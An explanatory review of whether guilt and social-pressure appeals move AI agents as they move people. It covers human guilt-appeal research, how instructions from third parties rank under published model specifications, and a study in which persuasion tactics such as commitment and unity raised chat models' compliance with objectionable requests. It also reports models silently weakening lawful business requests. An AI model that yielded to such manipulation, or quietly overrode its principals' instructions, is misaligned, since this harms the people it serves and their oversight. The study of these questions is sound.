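# Do guilt appeals move AI agents the way they move people?

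## Guilt, obligation and whom an agent answers to

A guilt appeal is a message meant to change its target's behavior by making the target feel at fault or answerable for someone's suffering. Charities, advertisers and health campaigns use guilt appeals on the public, relatives use them on each other, and psychologists have spent about sixty years measuring how well they work. Language models now receive them too. Many of these models also read email, browse the web, edit files and issue refunds on someone's behalf, and anyone who can get a message to one can accuse it of having done harm. The question is whether the findings on people predict how these models respond.

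Suppose Maria runs a small bakery and lets an AI agent manage her email and files. A stranger emails the bakery and tells the agent that a message it sent last week hurt them badly, and that it must now put things right by deleting a spreadsheet Maria needs for her tax return. A human assistant in the same position might feel dreadful but would probably still leave the file alone, or at least ask Maria first. The agent might do the same, or it might apologise and delete the file.

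### Guilt and its neighbours

*When guilt works* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2023), a statistical review of 26 studies, traces guilt to a kind of self-evaluation in which people compare what they did with their moral and social standards and find a gap. On this account, a guilt appeal has to produce guilt and then offer a way to cope with it. It produces guilt by pointing to a harm, and often to the target's responsibility for that harm and control over its cause. The way to cope is usually something the target can do to make up for the harm, such as apologizing or offering compensation. The stranger's email has both parts, and the deletion serves as the repair. The definition depends on what the sender tries to do, so it fits a message to a machine whether or not the machine feels anything.

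In an obligation appeal, the sender says or implies that the target owes something, for example in return for a favour or a concession. If the stranger had forwarded a lost invoice to the bakery last month and now asked for the deletion as a fair return, the stranger would be claiming a debt without accusing the agent of doing anything wrong. In people, however, guilt and obligation are not clearly separate. Peng and colleagues describe an "existential" guilt that comes from a sense of social duty and needs no misdeed, as in survivors of a natural disaster or workers who keep their jobs during layoffs.

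Psychologists also study guilt without using a message to create it. In an induced transgression, the experimenter leads a person to do something wrong, or to believe they have, before anyone asks them for something. The equivalent for Maria's agent would be sending a customer's phone number to the whole mailing list and then receiving a request. The difference matters for agents because a stranger's accusation may be false, and an agent with access to its own sent mail can sometimes check.

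Several other kinds of pressure are easy to confuse with guilt. One is shame, which concerns the whole self. Peng and colleagues say that guilt attaches to something changeable, such as a particular act, while shame attaches to something stable, such as character. In their review of earlier work, apologies were associated with guilt but not with shame. An email calling Maria's agent a cruel and worthless program would be an attempt to shame it. A description of the stranger's misery, with no suggestion that the agent caused it, would be an appeal to pity. A threat to sue the bakery works through fear, and a ten-minute deadline works through urgency.

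One email can contain all of these, and prompts in studies on models often do. If the agent then deletes the spreadsheet, the experimenter cannot tell which of them caused the deletion. Research on people has a milder version of this problem. According to Peng and colleagues, some experimenters tried to elicit guilt by showing a victim's suffering and blaming the reader for it, while others showed only the suffering, which could just as well produce pity.

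### Agents, principals and strangers

Here, an agent is a language model that acts through tools such as email, a browser, files or a refund system. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) use the term in much the same way in *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week study in which twenty researchers probed live agents for weaknesses. They describe an agent as a system that plans and takes actions over many steps towards a goal. They call the person who sets up an agent and controls its permissions its owner, and everyone else who talks to it a non-owner. They also warn that the identity a sender displays is not the same as verified authority.

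A principal is a person or organisation whose instructions the agent should follow and whose interests it serves. Maria is a principal, while the stranger is a third party. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Under it, Claude should give weight to its principals' instructions and act on their behalf. Claude should also weigh third parties' interests, but having those interests does not entitle them to give it orders.

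OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of intended behaviour, ranks instructions by six levels of authority. Root rules come only from the Spec itself, and nobody can override them. Below them are system rules, which OpenAI sets; instructions from developers who build products on the models; requests from users; and guidelines, which are defaults that context alone can override. The lowest level, called "No Authority", contains the model's own earlier messages, tool output and quoted text. Maria's agent reads the stranger's email through a tool, so the demand in it has no authority, and the agent should not treat it as an instruction unless someone higher up has delegated authority to it. For example, Maria could tell the agent to carry out whatever her accountant asks for by email. OpenAI also wants to keep lower-level content from changing how a model interprets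 the principles above it, and it lists moral arguments as one example of such content.

OpenAI replaced that edition on 29 October 2026, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new text groups the guidance around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two editions line by line and judged the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". But he found that the list of risks now has manipulation by third parties as a separate item, and that the duty to control side effects has moved from root level to user level, where a user can explicitly override it.

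Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) takes a similar position with looser rules. It lists three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and the users who talk to it. Claude should trust them in roughly that order, but the order is not strict, and operators cannot take certain protections away from users. Emails, documents, search results and tool outputs are "conversational inputs", and Claude should treat any instructions in them as information. In Anthropic's example, when a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should not follow them directly but should consider their presence when working out what its principals would want. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests.

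One practical reason to treat a complaint as information is that anyone can write to the bakery, and the agent usually can't tell who they are or whether they are hurt. If complaints bound the agent, a stranger could control Maria's files by sending a distressing email. The agent shouldn't ignore the complaint either, because it might be true, and Maria would surely want to hear about an injured customer. The complaint can change what the agent checks, what it reports to her and how it answers the stranger, but it doesn't give the stranger authority over the spreadsheet.

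The two companies differ in how much they allow moral arguments to influence their models. Askell and Carlsmith place being broadly ethical above being helpful, and in most cases they prefer good judgment to fixed rules. This means a third party with a real grievance can properly affect what Claude does, but it also gives someone with a fake grievance a way to try to manipulate it. They acknowledge that clear rules make a model harder to manipulate into bad behaviour. OpenAI relies more on rules, and Mowshowitz thinks the gap between the companies has widened with the new edition. Models may not behave as either document describes. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, and Anthropic makes a similar admission about Claude.

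### When giving way is right

Some complaints are justified. Suppose the agent really did paste the stranger's home address into the bakery's online newsletter, and the stranger sends a guilt-laden message asking it to take the address down. The agent can check the newsletter and see the mistake. Maria already lets it edit the newsletter, and she doesn't need the address there. An agent that removes the address, apologises and reports the mistake to Maria has done its job well, even though a guilt appeal prompted it. A researcher who scored every concession as a failure would mark this agent down and give full marks to one that ignored all complaints.

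The request to delete the spreadsheet fails for other reasons. Even if the agent did hurt the stranger, deleting Maria's tax records would not repair the harm, and Maria has not authorised it. OpenAI's 2025 Spec lists deleting a file among the actions that can be hard or impossible to reverse and that call for extra care.

An agent can nearly always ask instead of simply obeying or refusing. The German trade site KIberblick, in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), highlighted an example from the new edition of the Model Spec in which an agent pays bills automatically but checks with the user first when the bank details have changed. Asking at the right moment may be hard, though. Shapira and colleagues rated their own agents at the third-lowest of six levels of autonomy because the agents could send email and manage files unaided but did not reliably recognise when they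 should defer to their owner.

### What counts as giving way

Studies of models record three outcomes that vary widely in seriousness. A model may say something it would normally refuse to, such as an insult. It may abandon its task, as Maria's agent would if it stopped answering customers because the stranger begged it to leave people alone. Or it may act against its principal, as Maria's agent would if it deleted the spreadsheet. Security researchers mostly measure this last outcome. Prompt injection is their term for text that someone places in material an agent reads in order to redirect the agent. The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the agent takes the forbidden action.

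A high rate on one outcome is weak evidence of a high rate on another. An insult in a chat window does little harm, and a model that produces one under pressure may still not move or delete any files. Chat experiments are far cheaper to run than tests with working tools, which makes it tempting to treat results about what a model says as evidence of what it will do.

Agents also depart from instructions when nobody has used guilt or any other pressure on them. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models the same 145 lawful business requests, such as drafting payment terms or an HR policy, and counted how often each model weakened or altered the request without mentioning it. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 42.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%, compared with 5.8% for the other 13 models combined. When AlShikh questioned the model about 65 of the Claude overrides, it admitted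 to substituting its own judgment in about three quarters of them. A test of guilt appeals therefore needs a cold baseline, which is the same model's compliance rate when the request comes with nothing before it. Without one, a researcher could blame the appeal for changes the model would have made anyway.

### Measuring an effect

Researchers report the effect of an appeal in several units. If 20 of 100 requests succeed without an appeal and 30 of 100 succeed with one, the increase can be reported as 10 percentage points or as 50 percent.

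Compliance is 30% with the appeal and 20% without it, a difference of 10 percentage points. The odds of complying are the number who comply divided by the number who do not, which gives 30/70 (0.43) with the appeal and 20/80 (0.25) without it. The odds ratio is the first divided by the second, or 1.71. A ratio of 1 would mean the appeal had no effect.

The correlation between receiving the appeal and complying, which measures how closely the two go together on a scale from −1 to 1, is 0.12. Hedges' g is the difference between two group means in standard deviations, with a small correction for sample size. If each act of compliance is scored as 1 and each refusal as 0, the means are 0.30 and 0.20 and the pooled standard deviation is about 0.43, so g is 0.10 divided by 0.43, or 0.23. Researchers call a g of about 0.2 small, and Peng and colleagues' average for guilt appeals on people is close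 to that, at 0.19.

The choice of unit can change the impression a result gives, especially when compliance starts near zero, as it ideally would for an agent asked to delete its owner's files. The table compares the example with a second one that has the same 10-point rise.

| Measure | Compliance rises from 20% to 30% | Compliance rises from 1% to 11% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage-point difference | 10 | 10 |
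| Correlation | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Hedges' g | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Odds ratio | 1.71 | 12.2 |

An odds ratio of 12 sounds enormous, but the agent in that column still refuses 89 times in 100. Odds ratios can make differences look larger in real data too. In AlShikh's figures, the two Claude models overrode instructions about six times as often as the rest, but the odds ratio is 9.25. Formulas can convert one measure into another, but they rest on assumptions that a yes-or-no test on an agent may not meet.

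### What "the way they move people" could mean

In the loosest sense, guilt appeals move agents the way they move people if they make both more likely to comply. But a model might treat a stranger's emotional accusation as a sign of manipulation and become more careful, and the appeal would then backfire.

In a stricter sense, guilt appeals move agents the way they move people only if the effect is the same size. Testing this requires a baseline for both groups, a shared measure and a comparable request. A comparable request is hard to arrange. Peng and colleagues' average pools attitudes and intentions with behaviour, whereas a test on an agent may count deleted files.

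Agents could also respond to guilt appeals under the same conditions as people. Theory ties guilt in people to responsibility, control over what went wrong, closeness to the victim and the chance of making amends, and an experimenter could vary these for an agent. If Maria's agent gave in just as often when the harm happened before anyone had switched it on, responsibility would not affect the agent as the theory expects it to affect a person. Even if the agent's average response matched people's, the match would then be something of a coincidence.

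Finally, guilt appeals might move models and people for the same reason. People who feel guilty want to be rid of the feeling, and making amends is one way to do that. A model might have something inside it that plays the same role, or it might have learned from human writing that apologies and concessions tend to follow accusations. Askell and Carlsmith expect Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default because it learned from human text. This is a reason to expect some similarity in behaviour, but it doesn't settle what happens inside the model. When Shapira and colleagues write that an agent "believed" or "refused" something, they are describing only its observable behaviour.

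If guilt appeals affected agents and people in the same direction, by the same amount and under the same conditions, someone could forecast whether Maria's agent will delete the spreadsheet without knowing the cause. The cause matters in situations unlike any that researchers have tested. A shared cause would be a reason to expect agents and people to respond alike there too, while similar past results alone are a much weaker reason.

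## What experiments on people found

Psychologists have studied guilt and compliance in two main ways. Some get a person to do something wrong, or to believe they have, and then ask for a favour. Others show people a message meant to make them feel guilty and measure what they think, plan or do afterwards. The first method produces larger effects, though psychologists disagree about whether guilt causes them. Guilt messages are closer to what the stranger sends Maria's agent, and on average they have little effect.

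### A wrong, then a request

Freedman, Wallington and Bless published three of the best-known experiments on induced transgression in 1967. They reasoned that people who feel they have done wrong want to make up for it by taking a punishment or doing something good, and that agreeing to an unpleasant favour could serve as either. *Ameliorative helping and the transgression-compliance phenomenon* (Chilenski, 1978) quotes their hypothesis that "guilt will lead to greater compliance in a wide variety of situations".

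In one of the three experiments, participants lied to the experimenter by denying that they already knew about a test. In the other two, they spilled a set of file cards and left them unusable. The researchers then asked them to volunteer for more experiments and compared their answers with those of people who had done no harm. Other psychologists in the 1960s and early 1970s staged different wrongs. They rigged equipment to blow up when a participant touched it, had participants give what seemed to be electric shocks to a learner, or handed a passer-by a camera that "broke". The favours were mostly small, such as an hour of someone's time, phone calls for a campaign to save redwoods, or help with dropped shopping.

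The average effect across many such experiments is moderate. O'Keefe (2000), in *Guilt and Social Influence*, reported a correlation of .28 between doing wrong and complying. Boster, Cruz and colleagues (2016), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Effect of Guilt on Compliance*, found a correlation of .26 across 47 effects. If 20% of people who have done nothing wrong agree to a favour, a correlation of .26 means that about 44% of people who have just done something wrong agree to it. Boster and colleagues also reported .35 after correcting for imperfect measurement of guilt and a restricted range of outcomes, but the uncorrected .26 is the better guide to what an experimenter would observe.

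Individual experiments can still find no effect. In *Emotion and prosocial behavior*, Dempsey and Mann led participants to think they had broken the researcher's computer, then asked them to fill in an extra questionnaire to help a professor. These participants agreed no more often than those whose computer had kept working.

### Whether guilt is the cause

People who have caused harm may help more for reasons other than guilt, such as wanting to look better to the experimenter or to repair the harm. When Chilenski reviewed the early experiments, he found that few researchers had asked participants how guilty they felt. Some of the answers they did get cast doubt on the guilt explanation. In a 1964 experiment by Brock and Buss, people who had given shocks to another participant rated their guilt, on average, below the neutral point of the scale. Wallington (1973) allowed people to lie about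 a test, much as in the 1967 experiment, and found no effect on sadness or on how they judged themselves. But Katz, Glass and Cohen (1973) found that people felt guiltier the stronger the shocks they gave.

Chilenski also worked on a replication of the lying experiment with Rivera, Silverman and Tedeschi (1976). Liars were not significantly more likely to volunteer than people who had told the truth. Participants agreed more often when the request came from the experimenter they already knew than when it came from a stand-in. Neither lying nor the identity of the person asking made any difference to whether participants turned up for the experiments they had promised to join. Only six of the sixteen experiments in Chilenski's main table measured helpful behaviour, and most of the others measured only whether people promised to help.

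His own explanation was that people help most when helping undoes the harm. In an experiment by Heilman, Hodgson and Hornstein (1972), a table leaf collapsed under participants and spilled another researcher's photographic slides. Participants learned from nearby notes how important the slides were and whether a prompt report would let the owner repair the damage. When the harm was serious, more people reported it if the owner could still repair the damage. But those who reported the accident did not also volunteer for an unrelated project of the owner's.

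Chilenski then ran an experiment with 44 students, who set anagrams for a partner and took dimes out of her pay when she failed to solve them. Afterwards, the students could help someone win back lost money. They helped their own victim more than a stranger, but feeling guilty or responsible did not affect how much they helped. With only 11 people in each group, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of guilt.

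Boster and colleagues, by contrast, coded their 47 effects for numerous features of the experiments and found no evidence that any of those features mattered. But a comparison across separate experiments can miss a lot, and experiments that tested the question directly support Chilenski on whom people help. In five such experiments, reported in *Guilty feelings, targeted actions*, Cryder, Springer and Morewedge found that guilt made people share more generously only with someone they had wronged.

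The kind of favour may matter too. In *Effects of positive and negative requests on compliance following transgression*, McMillen and colleagues (1974) asked people to circulate a petition for either a socially desirable cause or an undesirable one. Doing wrong beforehand raised compliance only for the desirable cause. McMillen and colleagues think people comply to raise their self-esteem, which helping an undesirable cause wouldn't do. The groups were small, with 22 people from each condition receiving the undesirable request, but the result is directly relevant to Maria's spreadsheet. After a mistake, an agent that resembled people in this respect might take more trouble over the newsletter but be no more willing to delete her tax records. Almost all the other experiments asked for harmless favours, so their averages are poor evidence about requests to harm someone.

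The stranger's accusation may also be false. Someone looking at a heap of file cards they have ruined can hardly doubt their guilt, and *Guilt is never to be doubted?* points out that earlier experiments generally gave participants no room to doubt they were at fault. An email does leave room for doubt, but people sometimes accept blame for things they didn't do. In *The Social Psychology of False Confessions*, experimenters accused participants of damaging a computer by pressing the wrong key. All were innocent and all denied it at first. Some had worked at a fast pace and then heard a witness claim to have seen them do it. They were more likely to sign a confession, believe they were guilty and invent memories to match than people who had worked slowly and faced no witness. People falsely accused with convincing evidence may therefore react much like people who have actually done something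 wrong.

### Messages meant to make people feel guilty

Peng and colleagues based their average of g = 0.19 on 127 effects from 26 studies with 7,512 people, but only 14 of those effects concern behaviour, and their average is 0.16. If 20% of people would donate without an appeal, a g of 0.16 corresponds to about 27% donating with one. The average effect was larger for intentions (0.29) and about the same for attitudes (0.14) as for behaviour.

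The overall average also includes felt guilt, which the appeals raised by 0.46. Making people feel guilty is only a step towards persuading them, so including it slightly overstates how persuasive the appeals are. Without felt guilt, the average is about 0.15 when each remaining outcome is weighted by its number of effects.

Individual results vary widely around that average. Peng and colleagues report an I-squared of 91%, so chance differences between samples account for only about a tenth of the variation. They estimate the variance of the true effects at 0.24, or a standard deviation of 0.49. If those effects follow a bell curve around 0.19, roughly a third are below zero, meaning the appeal had the opposite of its intended effect. Someone who knows only that a message is a guilt appeal can't predict its effect with much confidence, even on people.

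Peng and colleagues ran statistical checks and found no sign that unsuccessful studies were missing from the literature. However, the four unpublished studies in their collection had an average effect of 0.01, compared with 0.22 for the published ones. Four studies are too few to settle the matter, but they are a reason to think the 0.19 figure might shrink.

Research on health gives a much larger estimate. Xu and Guo (2018), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of Guilt on Health-Related Attitudes and Intentions*, combined eight studies with 2,061 people and found a correlation of .49. The table puts the reviews on roughly the same scale, using a conversion that assumes two groups of equal size.

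| Review | What people experienced | What researchers measured | Published result | Approximate g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Keefe | A wrong, then a request | Compliance | r = .28 | 0.58 |
| Boster and colleagues | A wrong, then a request | Compliance | r = .26 | 0.54 |
| Xu and Guo | Health messages | Attitudes and intentions | r = .49 | 1.12 |
| Peng and colleagues | Guilt messages on any topic | All outcomes | g = 0.19 | 0.19 |
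| Peng and colleagues | Guilt messages on any topic | Behaviour only | g = 0.16 | 0.16 |

Part of the gap comes from what happened to the participants, since having just ruined another person's work is different from reading a leaflet. Peng and colleagues add that Boster and O'Keefe assumed guilt was driving the transgressors, so their figures don't estimate the effect of a guilt appeal.

The gap between the two reviews of messages has more to do with which studies they included. Peng and colleagues accepted only experiments that compared a guilt appeal with an emotionally neutral condition, a rule that alone excluded 1,014 of the 1,168 articles they screened. They object that several of Xu and Guo's studies changed something other than guilt, such as people's idea of what is normal. Health messages had an average effect of −0.01 in their own review, though from only two studies. They suggest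 that the difference arose partly because they counted outcomes such as perceived threat, while Xu and Guo counted only attitudes and intentions.

The 0.16 figure is the most suitable of these for forecasting an agent's behaviour because it comes from messages, uses a neutral comparison, and measures what people did.

### Blame and ways to make amends

Peng and colleagues found that appeals that only described the harm had an average effect of 0.36 in 14 studies, compared with 0.08 in 12 studies for appeals that held the reader responsible. This is the reverse of what we would expect from the theory of guilt, in which people feel guilty about harm they are responsible for.

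They offer two explanations. Readers may not accept the blame, since people can admit to causing something and still justify it or deny that it was wrong. Or an appeal may work better when it draws on a general sense of duty, the "existential" guilt that people can feel without having done anything wrong. In Scientific American's *Guilt-Tripping for the Public Good Often Achieves Its Intended Result*, Peng says people feel guilty even about suffering on the other side of the world. In Washington State University's *Guilt not as persuasive if directly tied to personal responsibility*, he advises letting people take on the responsibility themselves rather than telling them it is theirs.

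The appeals without blame may simply have worked through pity. The difference between 0.08 and 0.36 could mean that blame made appeals less effective, that pity made them more effective, or both.

Guilt appeals seem to work better when they offer a way to make amends. Appeals that recommended a reparative action averaged 0.22, while those that didn't averaged −0.20, though the second figure comes from just three studies. Peng and colleagues think guilty people look for a readily available way to relieve the feeling. Suggesting a remedy can also annoy people. In experiments by Graton and Ric (2017), guilt drew people's attention to subtle hints about making amends, but an outright demand, such as a request for a donation, could make them feel coerced.

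These averages compare different studies, and the studies differ in many ways at once. An appeal that blames the reader may also be shorter, or more recent, or about a different topic. Peng and colleagues therefore put all their theoretical features into one regression, which estimates what each contributes while holding the others constant. Most of the differences became uncertain:

| Feature of the appeal | Average with it | Average without it | Estimate in the joint regression | 95% interval |
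|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blames the reader | 0.08 | 0.36 | −0.28 | −0.60 to 0.04 |
| Says the reader could control the cause | 0.18 | 0.22 | −0.15 | −2.54 to 2.24 |
| Presents the cause as changeable | 0.23 | 0.09 | +0.18 | −0.14 to 0.49 |
| Recommends a reparative action | 0.22 | −0.20 | +0.56 | −0.44 to 1.56 |

Blame comes closest to remaining significant, but its interval just includes zero. The estimate for reparative action is large, but its interval is so wide that the data fit either a strong benefit or a moderate harm. Peng and colleagues mark the effect of control as significant, which must be a mistake, since the interval they print next to it runs from −2.54 to 2.24. The differences between outcomes did remain significant, with appeals raising felt guilt more than they changed attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

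Closeness to the victim also did not have the effect that theory suggests. Appeals about someone in a personal relationship with the reader averaged 0.20 and appeals about strangers 0.15, while appeals about animals, nature and other non-human victims averaged 0.27. In the joint regression, these differences could not be distinguished from noise. If agents respond as people do, being a stranger would probably not much weaken the appeal of the stranger who writes to Maria's agent.

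The average effect was 0.21 when researchers measured the outcome immediately and 0.13 when they measured it within a week. In the only study that waited longer, the effect was −0.03. An agent usually acts within seconds of reading a message, so the immediate figure is the fairer comparison.

### Stronger appeals

O'Keefe compared five studies that varied how explicit a guilt appeal was. According to Peng and colleagues, the more explicit appeals were less persuasive, with a correlation of −.26. This effect is about as strong as the positive effect of actually doing wrong, but it rests on only five studies.

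Turner and Rains's *Guilt Appeals in Persuasive Communication* (2021) returned to the question of whether more intense guilt appeals persuade more. Some researchers had reported that persuasion rises steadily with intensity, and others that it follows a curve, as it would if moderate guilt worked best. Across 26 comparisons of more and less intense appeals, the more intense versions made people feel guiltier (r = .29) and angrier (r = .24, from eight comparisons). But the amount of extra guilt did not predict the amount of extra persuasion, either in a straight line or in a curve.

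Turner and Rains tested whether anger had cancelled out the effect of guilt by controlling for anger in the eight comparisons that had measured it. The result stayed the same, but eight comparisons may be too few to reveal an effect of anger. Their main analysis is also limited because it compared guilt and persuasion across different experiments, and experiments on blood donation and on shopping bags differ in much else besides guilt. More guilt could therefore still produce more persuasion within a single, well-controlled situation.

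In at least one experiment, the effect of a guilt appeal's intensity depended on who was asking. Turner, Mabry-Flynn and colleagues (2017), in *The effects of guilt-appeal intensity on persuasive and emotional outcomes*, wrote advertisements for reusable bags at several levels of guilt. The commercial version told people to buy a particular brand, and the non-profit version told them to use reusable bags of any make. For the commercial version, moderate guilt produced better attitudes to the brand than high guilt. People liked the non-profit version more and found it more persuasive as the guilt increased. The sponsor's motive may not fully explain the difference, because the commercial version also asked people to spend money.

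"High" and "low" intensity have no fixed meaning in this research. Experimenters usually raise the intensity by using stronger language, and one team's high version could be another's moderate one. This may be why the studies disagree so much. It also means nobody can use them to plot how people's compliance changes with intensity and then check whether a model follows the same curve. An experimenter would have to show the same graded set of messages to both people and models.

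### Noticing the tactic

Friestad and Wright's persuasion knowledge model (1994) is the standard account of how people deal with attempts to influence them. People learn over a lifetime how advertisers, salespeople and relatives try to persuade them, and they use that knowledge to interpret what someone is doing and decide how to respond. A listener who sees a sad story as a sales technique interprets it differently from one who takes it at face value. The model doesn't imply that people always resist a tactic they recognise. For example, a donor may see that a charity is playing on their emotions and give anyway.

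Strong guilt appeals seem to be easy to spot. Singh, Crisafulli and Quamina (2020), in *How intensity of cause-related marketing guilt appeals influences consumers*, studied advertisements in which a company supports a good cause. They found that viewers tried to work out the company's motives, and that highly emotional advertisements made them suspicious. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 250 British consumers watched one-minute videos about child hunger and childhood cancer. They thought better of the companies behind the gentler videos and doubted the commitment of those behind the harsher ones. But the harsher videos showed starving children while the gentler ones showed children beating cancer, so viewers may have been responding to hope as well as to the gentler tone.

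People can also resist a guilt appeal without suspecting the person making it. In *Emotional Compatibility and the Effectiveness of Antidrinking Messages*, Agrawal and Duhachek (2010) found that guilt-based messages about drinking worked less well on people who already felt guilty about something else. Their explanation is that people who feel bad already want to feel better, so they play down the idea that they could cause the harm in the message. This suggests that, at least among people, a second accusation may not build on the first. It also seems to conflict with the experiments on induced wrongs, where guilt is supposed to make people more compliant. The two findings can both be true if guilty people welcome a chance to do good but resist being told they are harmful.

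Psychologists call some of this resistance reactance, a term from Brehm's work in 1966 for the urge to resist when someone seems to threaten one's freedom to choose. A person can feel it without thinking about tactics, and most studies of guilt appeals can't distinguish it from suspicion. Either one should make a heavy-handed appeal do worse than a light one, but a sincere motive should reduce suspicion, while an easy way to say no should reduce reactance.

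### A thousand conversations about a donation

Most of these experiments used a single message, but an agent may face a sender who replies, insists and changes approach. The closest human data on this come from conversations. In *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, Petrova, Sokol and State (2026) analysed 1,017 written dialogues in which one online worker tried to persuade another to donate part of their pay to the charity Save the Children. They used three language models to label each of the persuaders' 10,600 turns with one of 41 strategies or as ordinary conversation, then compared the labels with who donated.

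When the persuader used guilt, 32.7% of people donated, compared with 56.0% when the persuader didn't. Guilt was the only strategy significantly linked to fewer donations. The average donation, counting people who gave nothing as zero, was $0.67 with guilt and $2.34 without. People also responded more coldly to guilt than to any other strategy common enough to analyse, and 27% of the replies immediately after a guilt appeal were negative.

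The persuaders chose when to use guilt, so this result may not show that guilt backfires. A persuader has no need of guilt with a willing donor but may well try it after two refusals. In that case, the person's reluctance to give led to the guilt appeal, rather than the appeal causing the refusal. The timing fits this explanation. When guilt first appeared early in the conversation, 45.9% of people gave. The share fell to 34.3% when it first appeared in the middle and 15.6% when it first appeared late, by which time many persuaders would have known they were failing. Only the late group differed significantly from the conversations without guilt.

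Petrova and colleagues tried to adjust for this by controlling for how positive and how interested the other person sounded. The odds ratio rises from about 0.38 to 0.60 with these controls (95% interval 0.37 to 0.95), so differences in mood and interest could account for a good part of the gap. But the measures cover the whole conversation, so the adjustment could remove too much or too little. The controls would remove some of guilt's real harm if guilt put people in a bad mood that stopped them giving, and they would leave in some reverse causation if persuaders sensed reluctance that the labels missed.

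The labels are rough as well. One model found guilt in 104 conversations and the other two in 35 and 36, and the three sets had only 16 conversations in common. Yet the gap in donations was close to 23 points whichever model's labels were used. A labelling accident is therefore an unlikely explanation, but reverse causation is still possible because it would affect all three sets equally. In a typical turn that the main model labelled as guilt, the speaker mentioned children dying of hunger and asked whether the listener didn't want to help. The speaker blamed nobody, so going by Peng and colleagues' averages, this kind of appeal should work well.

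The same problem may make other strategies look more effective than they are. When persuaders offered something in return, such as matching the gift, 72.2% of people gave. But the example Petrova and colleagues quote begins with the persuader cheering the other person on, apparently after that person had already agreed to give. All the strategy categories together explain only about 1.5% of the variation in who gave.

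An experimenter could remove the reverse causation by randomly choosing which conversations include a guilt appeal, and at what point. This would be slow and expensive with people but easy with agents, because a researcher can copy the same conversation up to a given turn and continue it with and without the appeal.

### Six predictions for agents

If AI agents respond to guilt as people do, six predictions should hold when a stranger sends an agent a guilt appeal. Testing each requires a comparison that changes only one feature and keeps the request and the agent's instructions the same.

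1. **A small positive average.** Guilt appeals should raise an agent's compliance slightly above its cold baseline. With a baseline of 20%, the human figure for behaviour would put compliance at about 27%. That figure comes from harmless requests, and McMillen's petitions suggest a smaller rise, or none, when the request would hurt the agent's principal. A fair test would include a request of each kind.

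2. **Explicit blame weakens the effect.** A message that only describes the stranger's suffering should move the agent more than the same message with a line added to say that the agent caused it.

3. **An offered way to make amends strengthens the effect.** An agent should be more likely to act when the message presents the requested action as a repair. The evidence from people is weakest here, because so few studies left the remedy out. For a clear test, the action has to be the same in both versions, so that only its description as a repair changes.

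4. **More intensity does not reliably bring more compliance.** Across a series of increasingly strong messages, compliance should not climb steadily. It might level off, fall or wander, and it might do so differently for a charity than for a business. An agent whose compliance rose with every step would be behaving unlike people in the studies so far.

5. **A real wrong works better than an asserted one.** An agent that can find its own mistake in its sent mail should give way more than an agent facing an accusation with nothing behind it. This is compatible with the prediction about blame, since knowing one has done harm is different from hearing a stranger say so. The human evidence is indirect, because it compares experiments on induced wrongs with separate experiments on messages. Convincing false evidence might close the gap, as it did for the people who confessed to damaging a computer.

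6. **Noticing the tactic weakens the effect.** An agent that identifies a message as an attempt to manipulate it should comply less than one that doesn't. Simply sorting agents by whether they mention manipulation would repeat the problem in the donation dialogues, since an agent already inclined to refuse may be more likely to mention it. The better test is to warn some agents about guilt appeals at random and leave the others unwarned.

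## Obligation and other social pressures tried on chat models

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, tried seven kinds of social pressure on three chat models. One of the seven pressures, reciprocity, is an appeal to obligation in which the user does the model a favour and then asks for something. The study did not test guilt, and in the published prompts nobody accuses the model of doing harm or asks it to make amends. The models had no tools, and the researchers recorded only their written replies.

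### The 2026 experiment

The seven pressures come from *Influence*, a book by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who co-wrote the study. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all smaller and cheaper than their makers' best. Each wrote out some reasoning before it replied.

The researchers used six versions of one kind of request that the models normally refuse. They kept only versions that the models sometimes granted and sometimes refused in a pilot, which left room for compliance to rise or fall. The results therefore describe borderline cases. A request that a model always refuses might stay refused under the same pressure.

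For each pressure, the researchers wrote one prompt that used it and a control prompt of similar length, tone and context without it. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, request, pressure and prompt type, or 126,000 in all. Another language model then scored each reply as a refusal, a partial answer that left out key details, or a full answer. Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, reports that these scores had a correlation of about .73 with those of two human raters, who checked a sample of 70 conversations. Dolan also reports that the headline rates count partial answers as compliance, so some of the "compliant" replies left out key details.

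Compliance rose from 35.3% with the control prompts to 51.3% with the pressure prompts. It rose in all 21 combinations of model and pressure, and the increase was statistically significant in 19. The table shows the average for each pressure across the three models and how the published example applied it.

| Pressure | What the published example added | Control | With pressure | Rise in points |
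|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The model has already granted an easier, related request | 47% | 83% | 36 |
| Unity | A sister asks instead of a stranger | 23% | 45% | 22 |
| Social proof | Other people commonly do the same thing | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Authority | A famous scientist asks instead of a stranger | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Scarcity | Time is about to run out | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Liking | The user praises the model's explanations | 19% | 26% | 7 |
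| Reciprocity | The user has put more work into a favour | 24% | 31% | 7 |

Commitment alone supplies about a third of the average rise. The other six pressures average 12 points.

The same team had found much larger effects a year earlier. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) ran 28,000 conversations asking an older model, GPT-4o mini, either to insult the user or to give restricted information. Pressure raised compliance from about 33% to 72%. With five other requests, the rise was 28 points instead of 39. In a pilot on the larger GPT-4o, they compared prompts with and without pressure in 49 cases. The model always complied even without pressure in 12 cases and never complied in 10. In the rest, pressure raised compliance from 23% to 33%.

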